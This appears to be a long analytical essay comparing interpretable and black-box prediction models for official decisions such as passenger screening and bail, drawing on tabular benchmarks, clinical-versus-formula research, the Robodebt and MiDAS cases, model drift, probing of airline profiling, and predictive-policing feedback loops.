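Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other methods on 20 tables, half with yes-or-no outcomes and half with numerical ones. Five of the other methods were black boxes, including random forests (which average many decision trees), XGBoost and a plain neural network. The researchers tuned every method by trying many settings and keeping the best, which took 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. A few tables where additive models do as well are enough to refute a strict trade-off, so this conclusion does not imply that the average gap is zero.

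Billa and colleagues used far more data, comparing 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables. They included no black boxes, so their results don't measure how much accuracy interpretable models give up. On the 137 tables with numerical outcomes, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, performed best. Characteristics of a table, such as its size and how close to linear its patterns are, predicted which method would do well. On the 79 tables with yes-or-no outcomes, the ranking was not stable, and the same characteristics did little to predict which method would do well. If a law prescribed one particular form, such as a decision tree, the loss of accuracy would therefore be unpredictable for the yes-or-no decisions that such laws mostly concern.

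The most careful comparison of interpretable and black-box models is *TabArena*, a benchmark by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025). They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51, excluding duplicates, toy problems, tables with fewer than 500 training rows, and tables made from images, among others. They then ran 16 kinds of model, most with up to 201 different settings. For each kind they also built an *ensemble*, a weighted average of the versions with different settings, which usually predicts better than any single version.

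The ranking uses the Elo system from chess. Each comparison of two models on the same data is a match, and the model with the lower error wins. A model rated 400 points above another should win 10 matches for every one it loses, or 91% of its matches. A random forest with default settings has 1000 points by definition.

Elo ratings do not show the size of a win, so Erickson and colleagues also report a measure they call improvability. For each dataset, they calculate the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the model's, then average these percentages over the datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. The last column of this table applies the average to a hypothetical example in which the best method has an AUC of 0.95.

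| Model (tuned and ensembled) | Elo, 2025 | Average improvability | AUC if the best method scores 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 6.4% | 0.947 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 8.3% | 0.945 |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% | 0.942 |
| Random forest | 1201 | 14.9% | 0.941 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 30.6% | 0.928 |

The EBM came 11th of the 16 kinds of model. LightGBM was 240 points ahead, so it should win about 80% of their matches. But in the hypothetical example their AUCs differ by only 0.003, and the EBM is ahead of the random forest, a black box. An agency that uses a random forest because it assumes opaque models are more accurate may well be giving up readability without gaining accuracy. The linear model, in contrast, is meaningfully less accurate. An agency that insists on a simple points score could recover most of the lost accuracy by allowing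 curves and pairwise terms.

The EBM's ensembled rating slightly overstates how well it would perform in official use, because an agency would want to file one model, not a weighted average of many. With tuning alone, the EBM's rating is 1236. LightGBM's rating also falls without ensembling, to 1450, so the gap between them hardly changes.

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, found something similar on a larger collection of 300 tables. Their additive model uses smooth curves and a map for every pair of features. Without any tuning, it ranked 11th of 29 methods on numerical outcomes and 7th of 32 on both kinds of classification. On average, it and the leading black boxes were only slightly more accurate than a plain neural network. However, the model has 190 maps for a table of 20 columns, so calling it interpretable is generous.

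The averages hide large differences between datasets. Koike's tests include a table of 70,692 answers to a health survey, from which the models predict who has diabetes. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.825, the EBM with pairs 0.831, and XGBoost and a neural network both about 0.82. (Koike left most of the methods at their default settings, which may have handicapped the more complex ones.) Complexity gained almost nothing on this table, while on the bicycle table the linear model's error was more than three times that of XGBoost. The contrast fits the theory. Survey answers predict diabetes only loosely, so many models do about equally well, whereas the hour, the day and the weather largely determine how many bicycles people rent. Smuggling, like diabetes, is probably only loosely predictable.

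### Reading the October 2026 ranking

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Depth*, published a newer ranking of 37 methods on the same 51 datasets. The tuned and ensembled linear model has a rating of 1033, LightGBM with the same treatment has 1483, and the best method, Google's TabFM, has 1883. The formula for turning a gap of *d* points into an expected win rate is

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

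LightGBM leads the linear model by 450 points, so it should win about 10^(450/400), or 13.3, matches for every one it loses, which is 93% of them. TabFM leads the linear model by 850 points and should win 133 matches for every loss, or more than 99%. It leads LightGBM by 400 points and should win 91% of their matches.

LightGBM's expected win rate against the linear model could be anywhere from about 88% to 97%, based on the ends of the 95% intervals for both ratings. The rating gap depends on the type of problem. It is 375 points, or a win rate of 90%, on the 38 classification datasets, and over 1,100 points on the 13 datasets with numerical outcomes, where the linear model almost never wins. Most official decisions about people are classifications, such as whether to search someone or grant a loan, so the smaller gap is the relevant one.

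A win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning model is. If model A has an AUC of 0.901 on every dataset and model B has 0.900, A wins every match and has an enormous Elo lead, but passengers would not notice the difference. A 93% win rate is good evidence that LightGBM is better than a linear model on most tabular datasets, but it doesn't show how many more smugglers LightGBM would find, which also depends on the threshold and the base rate.

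### Foundation models for tables

TabFM's rating raises the question of whether an accuracy gap that had looked small has widened again. TabFM is a *tabular foundation model*, a new kind of neural network that developers train in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial, rather than from scratch on each table like an ordinary model. An analyst gives it rows with known outcomes together with a new row, and it predicts the missing outcome without changing its weights. The model is therefore frozen, but swapping in different example rows can change a traveller's score, just as changing a language model's prompt can change its output.

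Tabular foundation models hold the top eight places in the October ranking. They also did well on other benchmarks. Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that the newest generation won about 83% of comparisons on TabBench V2, a set of classification datasets maintained by the Paris company NeuralkAI. In tests by the consultancy AIMultiple, on tables of 1,001 to 10,000 rows with both numbers and categories, the best foundation model had an average AUC of 0.855, against 0.834 for the best older method. On larger mixed tables, the figures were 0.892 and 0.876.

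In both cases the foundation model removes about 13% of the remaining error. The *TabArena* figures from 2025 imply that switching from an EBM to LightGBM removes roughly 7%. The comparison is rough, because the two estimates come from different datasets and AIMultiple is a weaker source than a research benchmark. But it suggests that moving from boosted trees to foundation models now removes at least as large a share of the remaining error as moving from readable models to boosted trees. Cai and colleagues did not include an EBM in their pool. If an EBM still trails LightGBM by about 240 points, its rating would be about 1250, and TabFM would beat it about 97% of the time.

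The gap has reopened, though Rudin could still call it small on many datasets. It is also hard to predict where the gap will be large. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) searched hundreds of measurable properties of the 51 *TabArena* datasets for ones that explain when foundation models beat other methods. One property passed their statistical tests, but it did not help predict the winner on a dataset they had held back. With only 51 datasets, they may have missed real patterns. Still, a regulator cannot currently tell from a table how much accuracy an interpretability requirement will sacrifice unless somebody builds both models and compares them.

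Some researchers are trying to close the gap by using a foundation model to build an interpretable one. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, start with one linear model for the whole table. For each new case, their method uses the foundation model's representations to find the most similar past cases and fits a linear correction to those cases alone. Adding the correction to the original model gives a set of weights for that one case, which directly produces the final prediction. Across 386 evaluations on classification tables, the method was 1.1 percentage points behind the foundation model it relied on, and it beat CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program, in 266.

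This approach comes close to offering both accuracy and a clear explanation to an officer who wants to know why the system flagged a passenger, because the officer can read exactly how many points each feature contributed. It would probably still fail the test in paragraph 194 of the passenger data judgment, because the system sets different weights for each traveller only when that traveller's record arrives, so nobody could have reviewed them beforehand. The officer also cannot see why the foundation model considered certain past cases similar.

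Other methods are called interpretable in a looser sense. *xRFM* had the best results on 100 tables with numerical outcomes, ahead of 31 other methods that included an earlier foundation model, and its developers describe it as natively interpretable. It shows which features, and which combinations of them, its predictions are most sensitive to. This helps an analyst understand the data, but a passenger could not use it to retrace a particular result.

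An agency might instead keep the black box and rely on post-hoc explanations. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested such explanations by adding up the effects they report and checking how closely the sum reproduces the model's predictions. Which explanation method came closest depended on whether the features in the tabular data were related to one another, as they nearly always are in practice. Several common measures of explanation quality were unreliable, and two rated a deliberately damaged explanation above the intact one. An agency that keeps a black box for its extra accuracy therefore risks relying on explanations that may not describe the model accurately.

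### When new cases differ from old ones

Nearly all these benchmarks split each table at random into training and test rows, so the test cases resemble the training cases. Erickson and colleagues chose random splits deliberately and excluded 68 datasets unsuited to them, such as those with rows ordered in time. Police data is closer to the excluded kind, since smugglers change their habits.

Dimitriadis and colleagues tested how models perform on cases unlike their training data. For each of several dozen tables with numerical outcomes, they used an automatic search to find a connected region of the data that was especially hard to predict from the rest. They held that region out of training and tested on it. They then compared how much R² (the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains) their additive model and LightGBM each lost relative to an ordinary test.

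LightGBM's R² fell more than the additive model's on 18 of the 22 tables where the comparison made sense. The average difference was 0.25, and the probability of such a result by chance was under 1% in the main statistical test. Two tables on which LightGBM failed badly raise the average considerably, but the median difference is still a substantial 0.12. A likely reason for LightGBM's larger losses is that boosted trees predict in steps, so they fill a gap in the data with the values they learned at its edge, while the additive model's smooth curves continue across it.

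If the result holds up, it considerably strengthens the case for readable models, because the advantage of boosted trees on benchmarks is small and comes from the conditions that suit them best. But the researchers compared only one additive model with one black box, used only numerical features, and tested no foundation model. They looked for gaps inside the range of the old data, whereas a smuggler's new route may lie outside it. They also kept the relationship between features and outcome the same, and traffickers who learn what the police are looking for will change that relationship.

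### Images, text and sound

Everything so far concerns tables whose columns have meanings. In a photograph the columns are pixels, and the brightness of any one pixel does not indicate whether the picture shows a knife. That depends on how thousands of pixels relate to each other, which a short tree or a sum of curves cannot represent. The same is true of the samples in a sound recording. Words in a text do have meanings, but much of the content lies in their order and context. No model that a person can follow from input to result comes close to neural networks at recognising objects, understanding documents or transcribing speech.

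There are a few partial exceptions. Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li, Rudin and colleagues built a bird-recognition network in *This Looks Like That* (2019) that compares parts of a photograph with typical parts of known birds and adds up the similarities. Its accuracy was within a few percentage points of ordinary networks with the same design. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained networks to identify named features first, such as wing colour, and then base their decisions on those features alone. These networks also matched ordinary ones fairly closely. In both cases a person can follow the last step, but a large neural network still processes the image, and nobody can follow how it identifies a wing as black.

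Some text tasks are a more genuine exception. In *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016), Armand Joulin and colleagues found that a linear model over words and short phrases often matched the deep networks of the time at tasks such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. A list of weighted words can still be good enough for sorting documents by topic or catching crude spam, but it is far less accurate than current language models when the answer depends on what a sentence means.

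The accuracy lost by requiring interpretable models therefore depends mostly on the kind of data. At an airport, such a requirement would probably do little harm to the analysis of booking records, but it would amount to a ban on the software that looks for weapons in X-ray images of luggage.

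## Rules written by people and rules learned from data

The readable models in those benchmarks all learned their numerical values from data. A mandate for human authorship is stricter, because it also requires officials to decide how many points a cash payment or an unusual route is worth. The loss of accuracy depends on which parts of the rule people write. Experts are usually good at choosing which factors to consider and much worse at deciding how much each should count.

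### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did better. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled studies of health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in a third to a half of the studies. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies and found that formulas almost always did as well or better.

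These studies compare a formula with a person who judges each case afresh, so they are evidence for having a rule, whether people write it or it is learned from data. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares fitted weights with a very simple hand-written formula. A person picks the features and decides whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and the formula then puts them on a common scale and counts them equally. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

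| Outcome to predict | Past cases | Features | People's own predictions | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades | 90 students | 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 111 students | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the people in every comparison, though the admissions committee's 0.19 is shaky because it covers only 23 of the students. Fitted weights beat equal weights only for the psychiatric patients, where there were 78 past cases per feature. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases per feature to beat equal weights. Small errors in the weights also matter little. If two features are unrelated, a score that counts the first double and a score that counts the second double still have a correlation of 0.8.

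Dawes concludes that people know what to look for but combine the information badly. In one study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the coded features did.

If the same holds at airports, hand-set points may serve a police unit nearly as well as weights fitted to data. A unit with 100 confirmed smugglers and 20 features has five smugglers per feature, too few to fit weights reliably. But hand-set points work only if officers choose the right features, and experts can be wrong about which features they use. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes an experiment in which a rule with two factors best matched the bail decisions of three-quarters of the participants, although judges say they weigh many.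 American courts apply tests with up to thirteen factors in trademark cases and appear to use two. A rulebook compiled by interviewing officers could therefore list the features they believe they use rather than the ones they actually use.

### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

Bail decisions provide the largest modern comparisons. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant without payment or to demand money, which often means jail for people who cannot pay. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) presents a score based on two features that experts already knew to be predictive, age and past failures to appear in court. A computer set the points using part of a set of 165,000 non-violent cases. Being 21 to 25 adds 6 points, being 31 to 50 adds 2, one missed court date adds 6 and two add 8. The rule releases anyone who scores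 below 10.5, so a 40-year-old with two missed dates scores 10 and is released without payment, while a 22-year-old with one missed date scores 12 and has to post bail.

Jung and colleagues estimated that this rule would release 84% of defendants, compared with the judges' 69%, and raise the share who failed to appear only from 13.3% to 13.6%. A random forest with 64 features did almost no better. Across 22 other datasets the gap was larger, with an average AUC of 0.87 for simple scores with up to five features and 0.92 for random forests. The judges' main weakness was inconsistency. Some released over 90% of defendants and others about half, and they released young people with four or more missed court dates about as often as older people with one.

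The estimate of 13.6% involves some guesswork, because nobody knows whether a defendant whom the judge kept in jail would have come to court. Where the rule and the judge agreed, the researchers used what actually happened. Where they disagreed, a model estimated the outcome from similar defendants. Those estimates will be wrong if judges notice something missing from the records, such as a defendant's announced plan to flee. Jung and colleagues tested how much their estimates would change if a hidden trait doubled a defendant's odds of release and either doubled or halved the odds of a missed court date. The estimates typically changed by half a percentage point. A trait that tripled the odds changed them by about one point.

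*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) avoided much of the problem by using data from New York City, where lenient and strict judges handle similar defendants. It started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known. A model of boosted trees then picked the riskiest of them to jail, until it had jailed as many people as a stricter judge would. This test doesn't require guessing what a jailed person would have done. In a broader simulation, which does require such guesses, the model cut crime (mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime.

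Trials of a real score look less favourable. The Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions use, assigns points for age and criminal history by the same rules everywhere. Local officials write the formula that converts the points into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge saw the score in randomly chosen cases. Seeing it did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following it automatically would have produced more false positives, meaning people required to post bail who would have stayed out of trouble.

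One likely reason is the threshold. In the Dane County cases decided without the score, the judge demanded cash in 25% and the formula would have done so in 36%. Kleinberg and colleagues removed this difference by comparing their model with judges at equal rates of jailing. But the threshold may not explain everything, because the harsher formula did not clearly reduce the number of people wrongly released, and the Wisconsin data were interim.

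In a similar trial of 9,855 cases in Utah, judges were far harsher than the score. In 53% of the cases they decided without it, they demanded cash bail when it would have recommended release. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, found that whether judges did better with or without the score depended on how bad one considers unnecessary bail compared with a new offence. The more weight unnecessary bail was given, the better the score looked. Researchers can use data to estimate how often each mistake happens, but someone still has to decide how much each one matters.

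Some judges do improve on a formula. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large American city where judges can override a risk score, and compared each judge with the score at the same release rate. When they overrode the score, 90% of judges did worse than it, and nearly 70% did no better than a coin flip. The overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10% beat the score, apparently by using information it lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money troubles, and the weaker ones on demographic factors such as race.

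Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, fitted small decision trees to the rulings of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. After the researchers set aside rulings that no good tree could explain, the trees matched at least 85% of the decisions of 17 magistrates. This match rate is limited evidence of rule-following because the magistrates refused release without cash in 82.5% of all the cases, and a tree that always refused would match those. The more telling result is that individual magistrates treated similar cases alike 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55% of the time, which suggests that each followed their own rule.

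The researchers also checked a sample of the unexplained rulings against the hearing records. Every one was explained by a data error, a charge outside the county, or a detail the magistrate had mentioned that was missing from the database. Any rule, fitted or hand-written, would have misjudged some of those people.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

Not every fixed rule improves on officials' discretion, although the bail studies may suggest otherwise. Two benefit systems show how much damage a bad rule can do. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. Benefits there depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The scheme divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

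Suppose a student earns 13,000 Australian dollars over ten fortnights without claiming benefits, then lives on benefits for the other sixteen with no earnings. Averaged over the year, the student's income is 500 dollars a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden 500 dollars in each of the sixteen. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 150, the scheme calculates an overpayment of 175 dollars a fortnight, or 2,800 in all, although the student owes nothing. An expert who reported to the official inquiry explained in The Conversation that averaging assumes stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time work, especially students.

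The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion dollars from about 433,000 people in this way, and admitted that it had no proper legal basis for doing so. The government recovered more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). In 2020 it reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, so there is no official count of how many recipients had been overpaid.

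Michigan's unemployment agency ran a similar system, MiDAS, from October 2013. When an employer's records conflicted with a claim, coded rules could accuse the claimant of fraud without staff involvement. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court recounted claimants' allegations that MiDAS also spread a person's pay over the whole quarter, including weeks without work. It sent multiple-choice questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit.

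The agency later reviewed its decisions and found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the software had made alone were wrong. An earlier, smaller review had put the figure at 93%. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong. In total, there were roughly 44,000 false accusations. Staff involvement seems to have halved the error rate, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

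The rule itself was at fault in both systems. Spreading income over weeks when a person did not work produces false debts even when the arithmetic is correct, so an officer who checked only the arithmetic would approve them. Without human checks, a weak clue led to accusations against large numbers of people. Before Robodebt, Australian officials had generally treated a mismatch with tax records as a reason to ask for payslips. Robodebt left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes years later. Some could not respond because of disability or distress, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the markers meant to protect vulnerable people often lapsed from their files.

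The government also continued Robodebt until November 2019, after people had found the fault. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) notes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. This was a failure of government more than of rule-writing, and the same government could have kept using a faulty learned model for just as long.

Even so, developers who fit a rule to data have to compare it with known outcomes, a step that people who write rules by hand can skip. Testing income averaging on a few hundred old cases with payslips would probably have exposed its flaw within weeks. The regular reviews that the passenger data directive requires would miss this kind of error if the officers remembered only the successful hits. Hand-written rules need testing on past cases at least as much as fitted ones do.

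### What people should still decide

One reason to keep people in charge of some criteria is that choosing criteria often means choosing between values. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted a new bullet, and opponents objected that it would cause worse injuries. Dawes describes how two researchers asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers counted the three equally and found a bullet that stopped people better and injured them less than the one in use. The city council accepted it. Denver could not have learned from data how to trade injuries against stopping power, and voters could hold the council responsible for the choice.

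People also know things that the records omit, and the best bail judges show that this knowledge can improve decisions. An intelligence report about a new smuggling method is useful before there are any past cases to train on. A person can also reject a feature that predicts well for a bad reason, as doctors can with the asthma term in the pneumonia model. Jung and colleagues left race out of their rules for legal and policy reasons, and found that including it would have made little difference to accuracy.

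In Verfassungsblog, Gerards objects to paragraph 199 of the passenger ruling because officials stereotype too. The bail research supports this objection, at least for case-by-case discretion. According to Angelova and colleagues, the weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, and after hearing about a violent crime by one released defendant, they jailed more low-risk people who had nothing to do with it.

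The objection has less force against written criteria. A stereotype in a rulebook applies to everybody in the same way, and an inspector can find it by reading the rule or counting whom it flags, so it is easier to remove than a prejudice that only some officers act on, and only on some days. But it does more harm while it lasts, because it affects every traveller it describes.

Having a computer learn the criteria from data doesn't remove the officers' stereotypes either. Gerards points out that training data carry human prejudice into the model, and this is worse at airports than in bail courts because a unit learns who was smuggling only from the passengers it searched. If officers mostly search young men from certain countries, most recorded smugglers will be young men from those countries, and a model trained on the records will recommend searching more of them. Officers who write rules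 from the same records will make the same mistake. Searching a small random sample of passengers would give both the officers and the model better data.

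## Freezing a model and letting it learn in use

An agency must decide whether and how to update its criteria as new cases arrive, no matter who chose them. It can leave the system unchanged, so that the original weights still apply ten years later. It can update the system at intervals and have people test and approve each version before use, as the CJEU expects police units to do. Or it can let the system adjust its own weights continuously, after every case or every night, without review. Paragraph 194 of the passenger data judgment targets this last practice.

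A system that nobody updates loses accuracy through *drift*, which is change over time in the cases it handles or in how their features relate to the outcome. If airlines open routes to new cities, a screening model has to assess travellers unlike those it was trained on, though paying cash may be as strong a sign of smuggling as before. This is covariate drift. If ordinary travellers stop paying cash, a cash payment becomes a stronger sign of smuggling and the model gives it too little weight, which is concept drift. Continuous learning can correct for both, but only if the new data are sound, and often the system's own decisions or deliberate tampering have distorted them.

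### How fast frozen models go stale

Hospitals are a good place to measure drift because they learn what happened to every patient, whereas police learn only about the passengers they search. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, a 2026 study, tested a model that predicts which children in an emergency department will need a hospital bed. It used several years of past records to compare a frozen version with versions retrained at different intervals. The frozen model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. With weekly retraining it fell from 0.851 to 0.838, so about a quarter of the decline would have happened anyway, presumably because admissions became harder to predict. Freezing the model left its AUC 0.039 lower in 2024 than weekly retraining did, and most of that loss came after the start of 2022.

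The damage to bed planning was much greater. The frozen model's average error in the number of beds needed each day rose from 2.7 to 10.6, while weekly retraining reduced the error from 2.5 to 1.8. A model can still rank patients in roughly the right order while getting their risks wrong, and this one increasingly underestimated how likely the children it rated highest were to stay. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports the opposite error in a small group of 152 later patients. The unmodified model kept an AUC of 0.88, but its risk estimates were too high on average and too extreme, although the mix of patients had hardly changed. This kind of drift matters when an agency flags everyone above a fixed threshold, because the agency would flag more people as scores rose, without anyone deciding that it should.

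Retraining did not have to be frequent to help. In the children's hospital data, monthly retraining did about as well as weekly. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, also from 2026, found the same with longer intervals. Its emergency model learned from 2016 and 2017 data and then ran on records from 2018 to 2023. The frozen version had an average AUC of 0.875, against 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022, probably because of the pandemic. The frozen model's AUC was higher in use than on its training data (0.860), so a hospital that compared the model only with its own earlier performance would have seen no problem.

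Some frozen models still predict well after a decade. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes ten models for public hospitals in Hong Kong, each trained on one year's admissions from 2008 to 2017 and tested on the patients of 2018. The 2008 model had an AUC of 0.852, the 2017 model had 0.878, and the best, from 2013, had 0.881. The factors that predict death in intensive care seem to change slowly, and the newest data are not always the most useful.

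At the other extreme, *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* describes models that predict which callers to a health service will hang up before anyone answers. Models trained before a change in staffing had an AUC of only 0.32 to 0.38 on later calls, which is worse than random ranking. Models trained after the change reached 0.72 to 0.77. Giving one of the old models additional data on how the call centre was operating also raised its AUC on the later calls, to 0.715, so part of the apparent drift was due to a missing feature.

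Drift is usually worse where someone is trying to avoid detection. In *TESSERACT* (2019), Feargus Pendlebury, Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues trained malware detectors on Android apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the following two years. One well-known detector's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was about 0.9 when the test apps came from the same period as the training apps, but averaged about 0.6 over the next 24 months. Smugglers also react to enforcement, so passenger screening probably drifts more like malware detection than like intensive care.

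### Probing a fixed rule

A frozen rule has a further weakness if the people it is meant to catch can test it. In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which gave each traveller a secret threat score based on ticket purchases. Officers did extra checks on the highest scorers and on a few passengers chosen at random. In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) explained how a terrorist group could defeat the system without learning what was in the profile.

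The method relies on travellers being able to tell when officers single them out, because someone unpacks their bags or sends them to a separate queue. The group first sends a member on a flight with no weapon and no plan to do harm. If officers flag that member, the group sends someone else. Once it finds a member who flies repeatedly without being flagged, it sends that person on the real attack with a weapon.

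Suppose an airport can search 8% of its passengers thoroughly. A thorough search finds a weapon 75% of the time, and the basic check that everyone else goes through finds it 25% of the time. If the airport chooses all its searches at random, the chance of catching an attacker is

0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 29%

Now suppose the airport chooses 6% of passengers by score and 2% at random. If the profile flags 60% of attackers, the airport catches 56% of them, nearly twice as many. But if the group has found a member whom the profile always ignores, only the random searches and the basic check remain:

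0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.25 = 26%

The profile has made the airport slightly less safe than pure chance, because it used up searches that might have fallen on the attacker.

A traveller who isn't flagged on one flight may still be flagged on the next, since their rank depends on who else is on the plane. Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated thousands of attacks with different assumptions about how well the scores separated terrorists from other passengers. If a terrorist group required four unflagged flights before attacking, the profile did worse than random selection, and with six it was useless. A more accurate profile hardly changed these numbers. But the detection rates of 75% and 25% were arbitrary, and the real distribution of scores was secret.

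Martonosi and Barnett (2006) replied in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* that probing can also deter attackers. They imagine a lone terrorist who will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. The profile has a 60% chance of selecting him for a thorough search, which he would get past 15% of the time. Otherwise he faces a basic check, which he would get past 80% of the time. Without probing, his chance of success is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 41%, so he attacks. If he makes a test flight first, he has a 60% chance of learning that the profile selects him, in which case he gives up. He attacks only in the other 40% of cases, so his overall chance of success falls to 0.4 × 0.80 = 32%.

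The reply works for one person but much less well for a group. If the profile rates five members independently, it has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of missing at least one, and the group's chance of success rises to about 74%. Martonosi and Barnett doubt that groups are that large or their members' ratings that independent, since intelligence services may notice the links between them. These assumptions are more plausible for drug smuggling, because a gang can recruit unconnected couriers, who risk nothing when their suitcases are empty.

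This attack works even if a frozen system is secret or opaque, because the group learns from the flags and never needs to see the weights. A frozen neural network is as easy to probe as a simple written rule. Updating helps only if the criteria change faster than the group can test them, and four flights may take no more than a week or two. Random searches are a cheaper defence, since test flights can't reveal whom officers will choose at random. Better basic checks also help, because every attacker goes through them. If the basic check in the first example found 40% of weapons rather than 25%, random selection would catch 43% of attackers. An agency can take both measures while keeping its criteria fixed.

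### Learning from the checks the system ordered

Continuous learning makes a system harder to probe, but it creates a problem when the system decides which cases produce new data. The police record crimes mostly where they patrol. If a program sends patrols to the places with the most recorded crime, the next month's records will seem to confirm its choice. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple mathematical model to study the consequences.

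A program that assigns police patrols can be modelled as an urn with red balls for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B. Each morning an officer draws a ball, patrols the neighbourhood of that colour and returns the ball. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. The share of red balls is therefore both the program's estimate of A's share of the crime and the chance that the officer goes there the next day.

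If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and on early luck. It may settle at 20% or 70%, and running the program longer will not correct this. If the rates differ even slightly, say 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols sent to B eventually approaches 100%. B's balls grow at a slightly higher rate, as with compound interest, so the process can be very slow. Starting from one ball each, by the time B has a million balls, A will typically still have a few hundred thousand. With rates of 10% and 20%, A will have only about a thousand.

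Residents also report crimes themselves, whether or not an officer is nearby, and those reports weaken the loop. Let a and b be the crime rates in A and B, and let the program give discovered crimes a weight w and reported crimes a weight 1 − w. In the long run, the share of patrols that A receives is the value of x between 0 and 1 that solves

w(b − a)x² − [w(b − a) + (1 − w)(a + b)]x + (1 − w)a = 0

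With rates of 10% and 20%, A has a third of the crime. It gets a third of the patrols if the program uses only reports (w = 0), 27% if reports and discoveries have equal weight, and 9% if discoveries have nine-tenths of the weight. Ensign and colleagues also found a correction that lets the program learn the true rates. It gives a discovery less weight the more often police visit the neighbourhood where they made it.

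The assumptions favour the police, since officers in the model find crime at its true rate wherever they go and residents report it equally in both places. If residents of A distrust the police and report less, the reports are biased too. Ensign and colleagues also cite a simulation by Lum and Isaac (2016) of PredPol, a commercial program, on drug crime in Oakland. In the simulation, PredPol repeatedly sent officers back to the same neighbourhoods, although health survey estimates implied a quite different pattern of drug use.

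Human approval of each update would not break this loop. A committee that met monthly to approve new patrol maps would see records that matched the program's predictions, and would have no reason to object unless some patrols went to places chosen at random. Freezing the program would stop the bias from growing but not remove any bias it started with.

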